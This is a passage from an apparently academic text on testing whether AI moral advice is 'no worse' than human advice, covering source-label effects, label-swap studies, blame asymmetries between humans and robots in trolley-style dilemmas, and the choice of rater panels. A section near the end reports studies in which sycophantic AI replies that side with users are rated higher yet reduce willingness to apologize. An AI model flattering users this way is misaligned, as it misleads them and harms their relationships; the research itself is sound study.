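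The drop of 19 points between the first two groups is hard to interpret because the question also changed. People might well prefer to ask a human and still find the AI's advice more useful this time. The drop of 7 points between labeled and hidden advice doesn't have this problem, since both groups answered the same question about the same texts. The usefulness ratings are consistent with this second drop. On a seven-point scale, people who saw labels rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's. People who didn't see labels rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher, though that difference could be chance.

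In four of the 20 dilemmas, people chose the AI less often after reading its advice. These were among the less emotional dilemmas, such as whether it is all right to move unattended gear on a beach. Appiah told the writer what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

The source effect is 7 points only if people in the hidden condition couldn't guess who answered. Let S be the AI's share of choices without any source effect, b the size of the effect, and p the proportion of guesses that are correct. The AI's share is then S − b with truthful labels and S − b(2p − 1) without them, a difference of 2b(1 − p). If p is 0.5, b is about 7 points. If p is 0.7, b is about 11.5 points, and the AI's share without any source effect would be about 58% instead of 54%. GPT-4's imitation of Appiah probably kept p low, and people who never thought about AI wouldn't have marked answers down for it. Still,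 unless the testers also find out what people guessed, hiding the sources gives only a lower limit on the source effect.

### Swapping the labels

A cleaner way to estimate b is to lie about some of the sources. In a label-swap experiment, researchers randomly attach a human or an AI label to each answer, whoever really wrote it. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, did this with replies by physicians and by ChatGPT to 65 medical questions from an online forum. Each of 1,454 people imagined being the patient and rated one reply. These were the average ratings for empathy, from 1 to 5:

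| | Labeled as a physician's | Labeled as a chatbot's |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT really wrote it | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician really wrote it | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The chatbot label lowered ChatGPT's ratings by 0.35 points and the physicians' by 0.25, with no significant difference between the two reductions. Averaging them gives b = 0.30. ChatGPT led by about 1.02 points when both had the same label, 0.72 when the labels were truthful, and 1.32 when they were reversed. The формula gives the last two values for p = 1 and p = 0. In a blinded test where raters guessed correctly 70% of the time, the lead would be about 0.90.

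The researchers excluded roughly a thousand recruits, including those who couldn't say who had supposedly written the reply. The final sample has about twice as many people in the physician-label groups as in the chatbot-label groups. If the groups started out equal, the exclusions removed far more people who missed or disbelieved the chatbot label than people who missed or disbelieved the physician label, and those who remained in the chatbot-label groups may have had stronger feelings about chatbots.

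Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, swapped the human and AI labels on texts closer to moral advice, about what to tell a friend who may be about to break up with a partner. They used the texts by people and by GPT-4 that earlier readers had found most human. In their first experiment, with 641 people, the label made no significant difference to ratings of overall quality. But almost a third of the participants failed to recall their instructions, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 500 people, adding a reminder on every page and a small picture of a robot or a person. The human label then raised quality ratings by 0.31 points on a five-point scale. In both experiments, GPT-4's texts received higher quality ratings than the human texts under either label.

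A markdown of 0.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 7.5 points out of 100, so the 10 points in the worked example are a little high but not unrealistic. In both studies, the difference between the texts was larger than the effect of the label. A source effect of this size would matter most when an AI and a human score close together, which is where a "no worse" test has to produce a result.

There is probably no single b, however, because it seems to depend on what testers ask. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell your uncle a laptop when another buyer offers $100 more. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than ChatGPT, by 57.6 to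 51.1 out of 100, but did not rate his advice as any better. They also found him more trustworthy, but only when the advice was to keep the promise or do something similarly unselfish.

The markdown may also depend on the answer itself. University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people trusted AI advisers less than human ones even when both gave the same advice, particularly when it rested on utilitarian principles. With financial advice, the evidence is mixed. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, wrote the same recommendations in the style of an AI, a financial planner and an online community, then showed them with correct labels, wrong labels or none. The effects of style and label were mostly additive, as the model assumes. But in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026), labels most clearly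 affected AI-style advice, which was rated higher with an expert's label than with none. Labels affected expert-style advice much less. If this also happens with moral advice, a value of b measured on the human's answers would be too small for the AI's.

### Is it a bias?

One view is that the source effect is plain prejudice. On this view, the advice "Phone your mother, and drive over if she doesn't pick up" is equally good or bad whoever gives it, so a rater who marks it down because a machine wrote it is no longer judging the advice itself.

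Some of the evidence is hard to explain in any other way. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, 110 people had a session with the same counseling chatbot, and some of them believed they were talking to a human. Those people rated the support at 7.12 on average, compared with 6.34 among people who knew it was an AI. The researchers then told them the truth, and their ratings fell. It is understandable that they thought less of the relationship, which went from 7.53 to 7.00. But their rating of how far the session had met their goals went from 7.64 to 6.89, although the session was over and they had made whatever progress they had made. (They had also just learned that the researchers had deceived them, which could put anyone in a bad mood.)

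The opposing view is that part of what a recipient gets from advice depends on who gave it. Perry (2026) argues in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* that people value empathy partly as a signal about the future. If a neighbor listens to the daughter for an hour, he gives up his time, and she learns that he would probably help again. A chatbot can produce the same sentences without giving anything up, so she can't infer this from them. On this account, people who rate the chatbot lower are reading the signal correctly. In Perry's experiments, the human effort that people perceived behind a response strongly predicted how much empathy and trust they reported.

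*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, and people rated them as more empathic when they were labeled "human". The effect came mainly from replies that emphasized sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. This suggests that the label does more than trigger a general dislike of machines, which should have lowered the ratings of every kind of reply about equally. "I feel your pain" is probably false when a machine writes it, but the truth of "your mother may be dehydrated" doesn't depend on who wrote it.

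The wording of an answer also doesn't show whether anyone is accountable for it. A nurse who gives reckless advice can lose her license, and the daughter can call her back and demand an explanation. Kapadia and colleagues point out that a text can reproduce a professional's manner without the expertise, review or accountability that a professional label may imply. If two answers are identical but someone is accountable for only one of them, it seems reasonable to prefer that one.

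These views conflict less than they appear to, because people discount machines' advice for different reasons. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military decisions, one participant wrote of a robot that "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness". This is a prediction that the robot will give bad advice. It should matter little once someone has read the advice and can judge it, and if it still lowers their rating, they are biased. A worry that nobody will be held responsible for a mistake is different, because reading the advice cannot settle it.

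Claims that the reader can't check fall between these two. Few patients can tell whether a paragraph about their aorta is correct, so it is sensible for them to trust it more if a physician wrote it. Landes and colleagues distinguish deferring to an adviser, where the adviser's credibility matters, from weighing the adviser's reasons oneself, where it doesn't have to. A rater who defers has good reason to use the label. But the purpose of a test is to determine whether the machine deserves that trust, so letting existing trust affect the score would be circular. Testers should hide the label from these raters and preferably find some who can check the claims.

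How people respond to advice is also evidence against the idea that the machine label makes them properly cautious, since caution should lead them to follow the machine less. Landes and colleagues found that advice moved people's judgments about equally whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from the philosopher, even though they considered the philosopher more reliable. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced people's judgments both under its own name and when the researchers attributed it to a moral adviser. So a low rating for the source may give the daughter little protection if she still does what the machine suggests.

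### What each view asks of a test

Someone who thinks the source effect is a bias should try to keep p close to 0.5. The testers shouldn't mention AI before the ratings, and should ask raters afterward what they suspected. They could also randomize labels on part of the sample to estimate b, which is better than comparing ratings by what people guessed. Or they could put the same label on every answer. If raters believe an AI wrote them all, the human and AI answers both lose b points, and the gap between them is correct. This requires lying to raters about half the answers, and it works only if they believe the label. Rubin and colleagues found that even replies labeled as human got lower ratings from people who suspected AI had helped.

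Someone who thinks the source effect responds to facts needs a test that truthfully labels each answer and describes what comes with it. The description might include the nurse's qualifications and a phone number, and say who reviews the system's advice and who pays if it is wrong. A blinded test would leave all of this out and could pass a machine that the daughter has good reason to reject. But a labeled test also allows prejudice to affect the scores, so its result can't show whether prejudice or the facts lowered the machine's score.

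Testers can separate prejudice against AI from reactions to facts about the system by changing those facts while keeping the words and the AI label the same. They could tell some raters that nobody checks the system's advice, and others that a named nurse reads it within the hour and is responsible for it. If the AI label lowers ratings less in the second group, the difference was about accountability, and the care company can address it by hiring the nurse. The remaining markdown may be prejudice, or it may reflect something the testers haven't varied, such as sincerity. They could test for that by deleting "I'm so sorry" and similar phrases from the machine's answers.

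Whether the blinded or the labeled result should count depends on the system's job. If the system decides by itself whether to call an ambulance, nobody needs it to be sincere, and the blinded comparison is the better guide to its judgment, although someone must still be accountable for its mistakes. People may also apply different norms to a machine that acts, which is a separate problem from how they rate its prose. If the system advises the daughter, she will normally know that it is a machine, so a hospital should want both results. If the system scores level with the nurse when the answers are unlabeled and 7 points lower when they are labeled, the source effect is at least 7 points, and the hospital should find out what causes it before deciding whether to ignore it.

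Meincke and colleagues suggest that organizations might show AI and human recommendations together and let people consider the arguments before learning which is which, though they add that this raises difficult questions about manipulation. Withholding the source is harmless in a test, because the raters won't act on the advice. But the daughter has to decide what to do about her mother, and if she would have wanted to know that a machine was advising her, telling her afterwards is too late.

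## How people judge the same choice by a human and by a machine

People may judge the same choice by different norms depending on whether a person or a machine made it. Suppose a carer finds a woman asleep in her chair and waits twenty minutes before phoning anyone, and the woman turns out to have had a stroke. Her family might forgive the carer, who was tired and remembered that she hates fuss. If a care system had made the same choice, they might want to switch it off.

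A judgment asymmetry is a difference in how people judge a human and a machine that make the same choice in the same situation. If such asymmetries exist, a machine can choose as well as a human and still be judged more harshly. Psychologists have looked for them since 2015, mostly with stories about trains.

### A runaway train in a coal mine

The psychologist Bertram Malle and four colleagues published the first comparison in 2015, based on two online experiments with 316 people in total. Participants read a version of the trolley problem, in which saving more people means killing someone who was in no danger. A repairman inspecting a railway switch in a coal mine notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill all four. If he flips the switch, the train will slow down on a side rail but kill a single miner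 working there in a headset. Other participants read the same story with an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" in place of the repairman.

Participants said whether flipping the switch was morally permissible. They also learned what the repairman or robot had done, and judged whether that was wrong and how much blame the agent deserved. According to a later paper on the same question, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, participants thought flipping the switch was more permissible for the robot than for the repairman, and far fewer called it wrong when the robot did it. They blamed the repairman considerably more for flipping the switch than for leaving it alone. They blamed the robot almost as much for leaving it alone as for flipping it, and more than they blamed a repairman who left it alone.

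People seemed to excuse a human who couldn't bring himself to flip the switch to save more lives, but there was only weak evidence that they expected a robot to flip it more than they expected a human to. *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* (Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz, 2021) reanalyzed the answers of 127 people in the first experiment. Of those who read about the robot, 73.5% thought it could permissibly flip the switch, compared with 65.4% for the repairman. With so few people, that 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 16 points.

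Malle and colleagues have since reported thirteen studies. According to Chen and Xie's *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), these studies found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas of this kind, but blame humans less than robots for doing nothing. The earlier difference in permissibility has mostly disappeared.

Judgments about what someone may or should do can differ from judgments of blame, because people can make the former before anyone acts, whereas blame comes afterwards and also depends on the agent's intentions and reasons. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine themselves in the repairman's place, and so find reasons for what he did, but have trouble doing this for a robot.

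### The same dilemma in Japan

Komatsu and colleagues gave the train story to 503 people in Japan. They then ran a harder version in both Japan and the United States, where the repairman or robot can stop the train only by opening a chute, through which a worker will fall to his death. Participants marked blame on a slider from none to the most possible. These are the averages, on a scale of 0 to 100:

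| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, Japan: flipped it | 38.3 | 36.3 |
| Switch, Japan: did nothing | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Chute, both countries: opened it | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Chute, both countries: did nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 |

People blamed the human and the robot about equally for intervening, but they blamed the robot eight or nine points more for doing nothing. The gap grew to almost 17 points among those who had said opening the chute was permissible and then learned the agent had left it closed.

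Norm judgments varied more between the countries. In the chute story, 50.6% of Japanese participants would permit the robot to intervene, and 39.7% would permit the human. The American figures were similar for both, at 54.8% for the robot and 56.8% for the human.

The blame gap was not statistically significant in the American sample alone, but this is weak evidence against it because the sample had only about 105 people for each combination of agent and choice. The researchers would have needed about 270 per combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as small as the one the Americans showed.

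A bigger worry is that the researchers excluded people whose explanations rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment, for example because it was just a robot or because its designers were to blame. In the chute experiment, this removed 25% of the Americans who had read about a robot and 19% of the Japanese. If everyone excluded had given the robot no blame, its average blame would fall to about 33 for opening the chute and 19 for doing nothing. People would then blame robots less than humans for acting, and only a little more for not acting. This is an extreme assumption, since some of those people may have blamed the robot anyway. But when a hospital's system lets somebody die, the public judging the hospital will include people who reject machines as targets of moral judgment.

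Malle also co-wrote the 2015 and 2025 papers and the comparison with Japan, which means that much of the support for the blame gap comes from overlapping teams and variations on one story. An earlier Japanese study by Komatsu did not find the gap, although its methods differed.

### Drones, lifeguards and forced medication

People sometimes blame a human more for holding back than for acting. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes a military dilemma in which a drone can launch a strike that may kill a child, or cancel it and risk a terrorist attack. People blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, perhaps because they pictured a soldier with orders. They blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. As in the mine dilemma, the choice affected blame more when a human made it.

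According to *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, people accept a human's decision to medicate a patient by force but reject a machine's, even if the circumstances and consequences are identical. Yet they allow both human and robot nurses to disobey orders that might violate a patient's autonomy. Bigman and Gray, in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, found a general aversion across driving, law, medicine and the military, and traced part of it to the belief that machines lack a complete mind. That aversion alone doesn't seem to explain the response to forced medication, because people should then object to the disobedient robot nurse as well.

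A series of experiments published in 2025 looked at passive euthanasia, in which a doctor lets a patient die by withholding or ending treatment. Whether people judged an AI doctor worse than a human one depended on how far the decision was automated and on the patient's autonomy. Where they did, it was partly because they believed the AI was incompetent and couldn't explain itself well. A hospital could test whether either belief is true of the system it plans to buy.

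Experiments on sea rescue suggest that people don't always want robots to save the most lives. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, who judged a robot more favorably when it rescued one innocent victim than when it rescued the two people who had caused the accident. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports that people judged human lifeguards no more harshly for one choice than for the other. People therefore give a human more latitude than a robot both to let people die in the mine and to save the larger number at sea.

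The philosopher Markus Kneer uses the term "value fork" for cases where people want an AI to act on different values from a person in the same situation (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Seminar*, 2025). A value fork is about what the machine should do, so it can exist even if nobody blames anyone. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) found one in the allocation of scarce resources. In that study, Chen and Xie report, people more often said that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total welfare than that a human should. For instance, if two patients needed the same hospital bed, some people might want an AI to draw lots but let a doctor pick the patient likely to benefit most.

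Kneer also distinguishes whether people have such preferences from whether they are right to have them, and the experiments can test only the first.

### A robot with engineers behind it

In August 2025, Chen and Xie tested the coal mine dilemma again with 1,002 American adults. As before, some participants judged the repairman and some judged the robot. Two new groups read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and one group judged the robot while the other judged the engineers. All participants were asked whether flipping the switch (or programming the robot to flip it) was permissible, and whether the agent should do it.

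| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, no mention of engineers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, after reading that engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman's choice and the robot's about equally permissible. With about 250 people in each group, the true difference could still be as much as 8 points in either direction, so the result is strong evidence against a large asymmetry but weak evidence against a small one. Chen and Xie didn't ask about blame, so their result is compatible with the thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues, which found that people apply similar norms to humans and machines but blame them differently.

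Mentioning the engineers made people less willing to permit the sacrifice. Permission for the robot fell by 9.2 points (p = 0.029). Permission for the engineers was 8.1 points lower than for the robot without engineers, just short of significance (p = 0.053). When people were asked what the agent should do, the corresponding drops were 10.4 and 13.4 points, both clearly significant, but neither the programmed robot nor the engineers differed significantly from the repairman. The experiment is fairly good evidence that mentioning engineers changes how people judge a robot, but it is less clear that people hold engineers to stricter norms than the repairman.

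Chen and Xie offer two explanations. Programming a robot turns a tragic exception into a standing policy, which people may find worse than a single desperate choice. Or people may object to giving a machine such a decision in the first place. Participants' written reasons lend some support to the second: 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots aren't moral agents, compared with 7.6% when the story left out the engineers. (A language model sorted the reasons into themes, and the researchers treat this part as tentative.)

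Engineers design every real care system. If the daughter thinks of the system as a designed product, her judgment may be closer to the lower figures than to the 71.1% for a robot with no apparent designer.

### Why the results disagree

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame*, found no asymmetry between blame for humans and blame for machines. In two studies, people blamed agents who broke a norm more than agents who followed it, and the difference was the same for humans and machines. In a third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other, whichever of them was the human. Meier and colleagues conclude that people hold machines to the same moral standards as humans if they see the machines as autonomous.

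This need not contradict the work on trains. When an agent has plainly broken a norm, people have less room to excuse it out of sympathy. In a dilemma, every option breaks some norm, so people's judgments depend on how much weight they give to the agent's reasons. Malle and colleagues think human agents have an advantage there.

The result also depends on which question people are asked. PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* describes an experiment in which people rated the morality and wrongness of a choice the same for a human and an AI. But they thought that acting in the trolley dilemma was less permissible for the AI, and that the AI deserved more blame for acting. A tester who asked only about wrongness would have found no difference. The permissibility finding also conflicts with the 2015 result, in which people were more willing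 to let the robot act.

Another factor may be how much people already agree on the right choice. Kneer and Viehoff expect little difference between agents in standard sacrificial dilemmas, because most people favor saving the larger number whoever decides. The 71.1% in Chen and Xie's study fits this, and so does the clearer split in Japan over the chute. But Americans were almost evenly divided about the chute and still drew no distinction between the agents. And in the experiment PsyPost describes, the asymmetry in the trolley case disappeared in the footbridge case, where saving the others means pushing someone to his death and people usually disagree more.

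People's judgments also depend on how they see the machine. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) draws on more than 80 earlier experiments in which people judged machines mostly by outcomes and humans more by intentions. The more ability to plan and act they saw in a machine, the more they judged it as they would a human. This could make a large difference in the case of the woman in the chair. Suppose that waiting is the reasonable choice but ends badly, with a stroke, one time in fifty. When that happens, a human carer can point to her good intentions, while people who judge a system by its outcomes would consider only the stroke.

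Small changes of wording can reverse a result. *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* found that people held a human more responsible for bad side effects than for good ones. After the researchers removed language about the agent's mental states and clarified the question, people praised both humans and robots more for good consequences than they blamed them for bad ones. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* reviews the wider evidence on whether people blame artificial agents less than, as much as, or more than humans. The findings are mixed and seem to depend strongly on context.

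The best-supported asymmetry is therefore fairly narrow. In train dilemmas, people who are willing to blame a robot at all tend to blame it more than a human for doing nothing. Studies of forced medication and sea rescue suggest other asymmetries. Nobody seems to have tested the case of an old woman who may only be asleep.

### Two readings of "no worse"

An asymmetry splits the human-level bar in two. On the same-act reading, the machine must choose as well as a human, with one set of norms for both. On the same-verdict reading, people who know that it is a machine must judge its conduct no more harshly than they would judge a human's. Without an asymmetry, a machine that copies a good human meets both. With one, they can conflict:

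1. In some situation, a competent carer would wait.
2. By the norms for carers, waiting is better than calling an ambulance at once.
3. People judge a machine that waits more harshly than a carer who waits.
4. So a machine that waits passes on the same-act reading and fails on the same-verdict reading.
5. People would judge a machine that calls an ambulance no more harshly than the carer who waits.
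6. So a machine that calls passes on the same-verdict reading. But by the norms for carers it has chosen worse than the carer, and it fails on the same-act reading.

The machine can avoid the conflict if the option people want from it is also at least as good by human norms. If phoning the daughter is as good as waiting, the machine can phone her and satisfy everyone. The conflict arises only where people want the machine to do something they would judge worse if a person did it.

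Sometimes a machine has no option that satisfies the same-verdict reading. In the chute experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, participants gave a human who did nothing 14.3 points of blame on average. They gave a robot 23.7 points for doing nothing and 42.4 for opening the chute, so it got more blame than that human whatever it chose. A human who opened the chute got 41.2 points. Compared with that human, the robot got about one point more for opening the chute and much less blame for leaving it closed. On this reading, whether a machine can pass may depend on what the human did.

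A non-inferiority margin can hide the problem. If the testers allow the robot up to ten more points of blame than the human, the robot that does nothing passes, because its average is 9.4 points higher. With a five-point margin, it fails. But a margin wide enough to absorb the asymmetry also lets through a machine that chooses somewhat worse than people do, at least when it makes a choice for which people don't blame machines more than humans.

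The conflict matters most for machines that act alone. If the system only advises the daughter to wait and she does, people will presumably judge her by the norms for daughters, though they may still blame the adviser. Good advice to a human suits human norms, so the same-act reading fits an adviser better than it fits a machine that controls the telephone.

### Blinding chooses the norms

Blinding doesn't settle which reading is right, because it assumes one of them. Raters who think a person wrote an answer apply the norms for people, and in the test by Aharoni and colleagues, nearly all the raters thought a person had. Even if the public would condemn a machine for waiting, blinded raters will still give full marks to its answer that the carer should wait. A bigger panel would only measure more precisely what people think of humans who wait.

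A company could therefore run an honest blinded test, pass it, and still face public outrage when its system does what it said in the test it would do. This could happen without either the raters or the public making a mistake, because they judged the same choice under different beliefs about who made it.

A blinded test could also apply the norms for machines, if testers told raters that machines made both choices. Raters might then prefer a system's decision not to medicate a patient by force to a nurse's decision to do so, but prefer the nurse's decision if they thought a person made both. Each test applies one set of norms to both choices, so the same-act reading is still incomplete until somebody specifies whose norms to use. Chen and Xie's experiment adds another candidate, the norms for engineers. In a test based on those, raters would judge what the company should program the system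 to do when the woman has been still for two hours.

The same-verdict reading needs a different test, with two groups of people. One group reads that a carer waited and the other reads that the system waited, with everything else in the story the same. Malle and colleagues used this design in 2015. It is not blind, because each group knows whether a human or a machine made the choice. A hospital that wants to know whether its system passes on both readings has to run two tests and decide beforehand what it will do if the system passes only one.

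### If people are just prejudiced

One response is to call the asymmetry a prejudice and drop the same-verdict reading. If the carer and the system knew the same things, made the same choice and got the same result, judging the system more harshly seems as arbitrary as judging a carer more harshly for having a foreign accent. Turing's request for fair play for machines suggests the same conclusion. On this view, the blinded test gives the right answer, and the public should learn to accept it.

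Some of the evidence fits a prejudice against machines. People who reject an AI doctor's decision because they think AI is incompetent are wrong about a system that has a better record than human doctors, and seeing the record might change their minds. But such a prejudice should show up more evenly across cases. People blamed the robot no more than the human for flipping the switch, and they found it acceptable for the robot nurse to disobey orders, so the harsher judgment, whatever its cause, depends on what the machine does.

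Testers could look for prejudice by showing the same people both stories. In the studies of the mine, each person read about either a human or a robot, so nobody had to defend treating them differently. If someone gives the carer 15 points of blame and the system 25, the tester can ask whether they stand by the difference. Someone who then moves the two ratings together probably never had a reason for the difference, but someone who keeps them apart because the system wasn't tired has given a reason that needs an answer.

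### If the machine has no excuse

The opposite reply is that people are right to judge the machine more harshly. The repairman has seconds to decide, he may panic, and flipping the switch means killing a man himself. We excuse him for freezing because most of us might freeze too. A robot doesn't panic, and the people who made it had months to think about how it should act in an emergency. Chen and Xie similarly argue that programmers have time, resources and foresight that somebody on the spot lacks.

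This is a good reason to blame the machine more, but it doesn't follow that the machine should do something different. An excuse makes a person less blameworthy for a choice without making it a better choice. Someone who thinks the repairman ought to have flipped the switch can forgive him for freezing and still think he got it wrong. A machine that also freezes makes the same mistake without his excuse. Parity itself is the problem here, because if human choices include many excusable mistakes, a machine that is no worse than a human may make just as many with no excuse.

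Testers can fix this by comparing the machine with a group of rested carers who have a week to discuss the case, instead of with one carer at four in the morning. The group has no more excuse for a bad answer than the engineers do. A machine that matches the group has met a standard that accounts for the time its makers had, and the daughter would have less reason to judge it more harshly than she would judge the group.

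The repair doesn't resolve every difference in how people judge humans and machines. Having more time is a reason to think harder about forced medication, but it isn't obviously a reason to forbid it to machines and allow it to doctors. People might give other reasons, such as that a patient held down by a machine has nobody to plead with. If such reasons are good, then some acts are right for a person and wrong for a machine, and comparing the machine with a human won't show which acts those are, whichever human is chosen. The testers would need a separate list of things the machine may not do, with an argument for each.

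The appeal to months of planning is also weaker for machines that learn. Chen and Xie didn't tell participants whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data. If a company trains a model on text and then puts it in charge of a flat, quite possibly nobody decided what it should do about a woman who hates fuss and hasn't moved for two hours. People can reasonably blame the company for deciding to install the system without finding out what it would do, but they would be blaming it for carelessness, which would be just as fair if the system had chosen well.

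### If the asymmetry comes and goes

The remaining reply is that these effects are too small and unstable to matter to a hospital, which has larger concerns. The 2015 difference in permissibility shrank as the samples grew. Chen and Xie found that ratings of the repairman and the robot differed by no more than a tenth of a point, and Meier and colleagues found no difference in blame. Where Komatsu and colleagues did find a difference, it was about a third of a standard deviation, so the blame that individuals gave to the robot and to the human overlapped a great deal.

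This is a strong objection to any general claim that people hold machines to a higher standard, or to a more utilitarian one. It is a weaker objection to the argument that the two readings conflict, because that argument needs only one kind of case in which people judge the machine differently and want something from it that would be worse in a human. A system that looks after thousands of people will meet many kinds of case. The company should look for asymmetries in the decisions its own system makes, such as when to wait and when to override a refusal, because an average over trains and drones can't show whether those decisions have them. An inexpensive study, with about 125 people judging the carer and 125 judging the system, would have an 80% chance of finding a gap as large as the one for doing nothing in the chute experiment.

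Instability in the public's verdict is a worse problem for the same-verdict reading than for its critics. Engineers could at least design for a verdict that was harsh but steady. In Chen and Xie's experiment, the robot, the train and the miners stayed the same, but mentioning the engineers cut the share of people who would permit the sacrifice from 71.1% to 61.8%. The repairman's figure was also 71.1%. If the standard allows a five-point gap and we go by the percentages alone, the robot passes under the first description but fails when the description, which the developer usually writes, mentions who programmed it.

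## Who does the rating

A developer who writes a system's description can usually also choose who reads it. In a blinded test, changing the rater panel can turn a pass into a fail even if the answers stay the same.

### What a rating measures

Suppose the tired daughter shouts at her brother for never visiting, then asks an AI system whether she was wrong. It replies that she was exhausted and that anyone would have shouted. She might like this reply, agree with it and find it useful because she sleeps better that night. The reply could still be wrong, for instance if her brother had told her he was having chemotherapy.

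Raters can therefore report approval, agreement, usefulness or correctness, and an answer can rate well on one of these and badly on another. Garcia and colleagues asked people whether they agreed with an answer, Meincke and colleagues asked which advice was more useful, and Dillion and colleagues included a question about correctness. The human-level standard is about correctness, but asking raters about correctness only gives their opinion of what is correct.

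In many other jobs, testers can check raters' opinions. A company that pays people to label faces in photographs can slip in pictures of people it has already identified, and stop using the workers who get them wrong. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, give the example of two dermatologists who disagree about a mole, which a biopsy can settle. For moral questions, testers can catch a rater who clicks at random or who approves of robbery at gunpoint. They can't easily catch one who reads carefully but is wrong about a hard case, because they would need to know the right answer themselves.

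Raters do miss things that matter morally. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 write almost 9,000 replies to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The friend and therapist replies were both more soothing than the default replies. But the friend more often endorsed the writer's account of what had happened and who was to blame, while the therapist more often offered another way to see it.

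Ordinary raters found these versions similarly helpful. When two clinically trained raters both identified an endorsement, a majority of ordinary raters noticed it only 60% of the time. Endorsing someone's account is sometimes justified, as when the brother really is to blame. But a panel that often misses that a reply has taken sides can't reliably judge whether it took the right one.

People may even give higher marks to advice that makes them behave worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 804 people imagine themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong. Some then read an AI reply that took their side, and others read one that didn't. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. In both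 experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the real ones. (The 2026 version by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* has a third experiment and 2,405 participants in all, and reports the same kind of harm.)

In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was in the wrong, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. The imagined disputes are better evidence that approval can reward bad advice, though Reddit users had decided by vote who was in the wrong.

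### Eleven experts and an advice column

If ordinary raters miss things, a natural remedy is to ask experts. Meincke and colleagues did this in autumn 2023, in the pilot for their experiment on disclosing the source, using the same letters and advice without labels. They invited 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi), offering each a $250 gift card, and 17 responded. The other raters were 69 MBA students at Wharton, an American business school, and 100 people recruited online.

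Some raters saw one piece of advice at a time and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7. Across the three groups, there was no significant difference between GPT-4 and Appiah, and the data could rule out an advantage for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point. Other raters saw both pieces of advice and chose the more useful one:

| Who chose | Share of choices for the AI | 95% interval, roughly |
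|---|---|---|
| Ethics scholars and clergy | 55.5% | 34% to 75% |
| MBA students | 51.3% | 43% to 60% |
| People recruited online | 59.6% | 53% to 67% |

The intervals come from converting the odds in the researchers' statistical model into percentages. Only the online group's preference differed reliably from an even split. With a 10-point non-inferiority margin, GPT-4 passes with the online group and the MBA students but fails with the experts. With a 5-point margin, it passes only with the online group. The experts chose GPT-4 slightly more often than the MBA students did, but it fails with the experts because there were so few of them. Nothing in the data shows that experts like its advice less than other people do.

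Only 11 of the 17 experts made these choices, since the other six scored advice one piece at a time. Their 55.5% is 61 of 110 choices, but the interval is more than twice as wide as it would be if the choices were independent, so they provide about as much information as 20 independent choices. This may be because some experts consistently preferred one adviser's approach.

A panel this small can still detect advice that is much worse. If experts typically chose Appiah's advice over GPT-4's four times out of five, a result like this would be very unlikely. But the result can't show that experts consider the two equally good, because it is compatible with their preferring Appiah's almost two times out of three. If other experts vary as much as these did, an AI exactly as good as Appiah would need a panel of about 100 for an 80% chance of meeting a 10-point margin. At $250 per expert, that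 would cost about $25,000, which isn't much for a company that wants to put its system in thousands of homes.

A larger panel would also let testers compare different kinds of expert. A pastor and a moral philosopher may both be good at ethics, but their training differs greatly, and the study was too small to show whether they chose differently. The experts also answered a question about usefulness, so the study couldn't detect whether any of them found Appiah's advice more correct but GPT-4's more useful to the letter writer.

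### The philosophers' checklist

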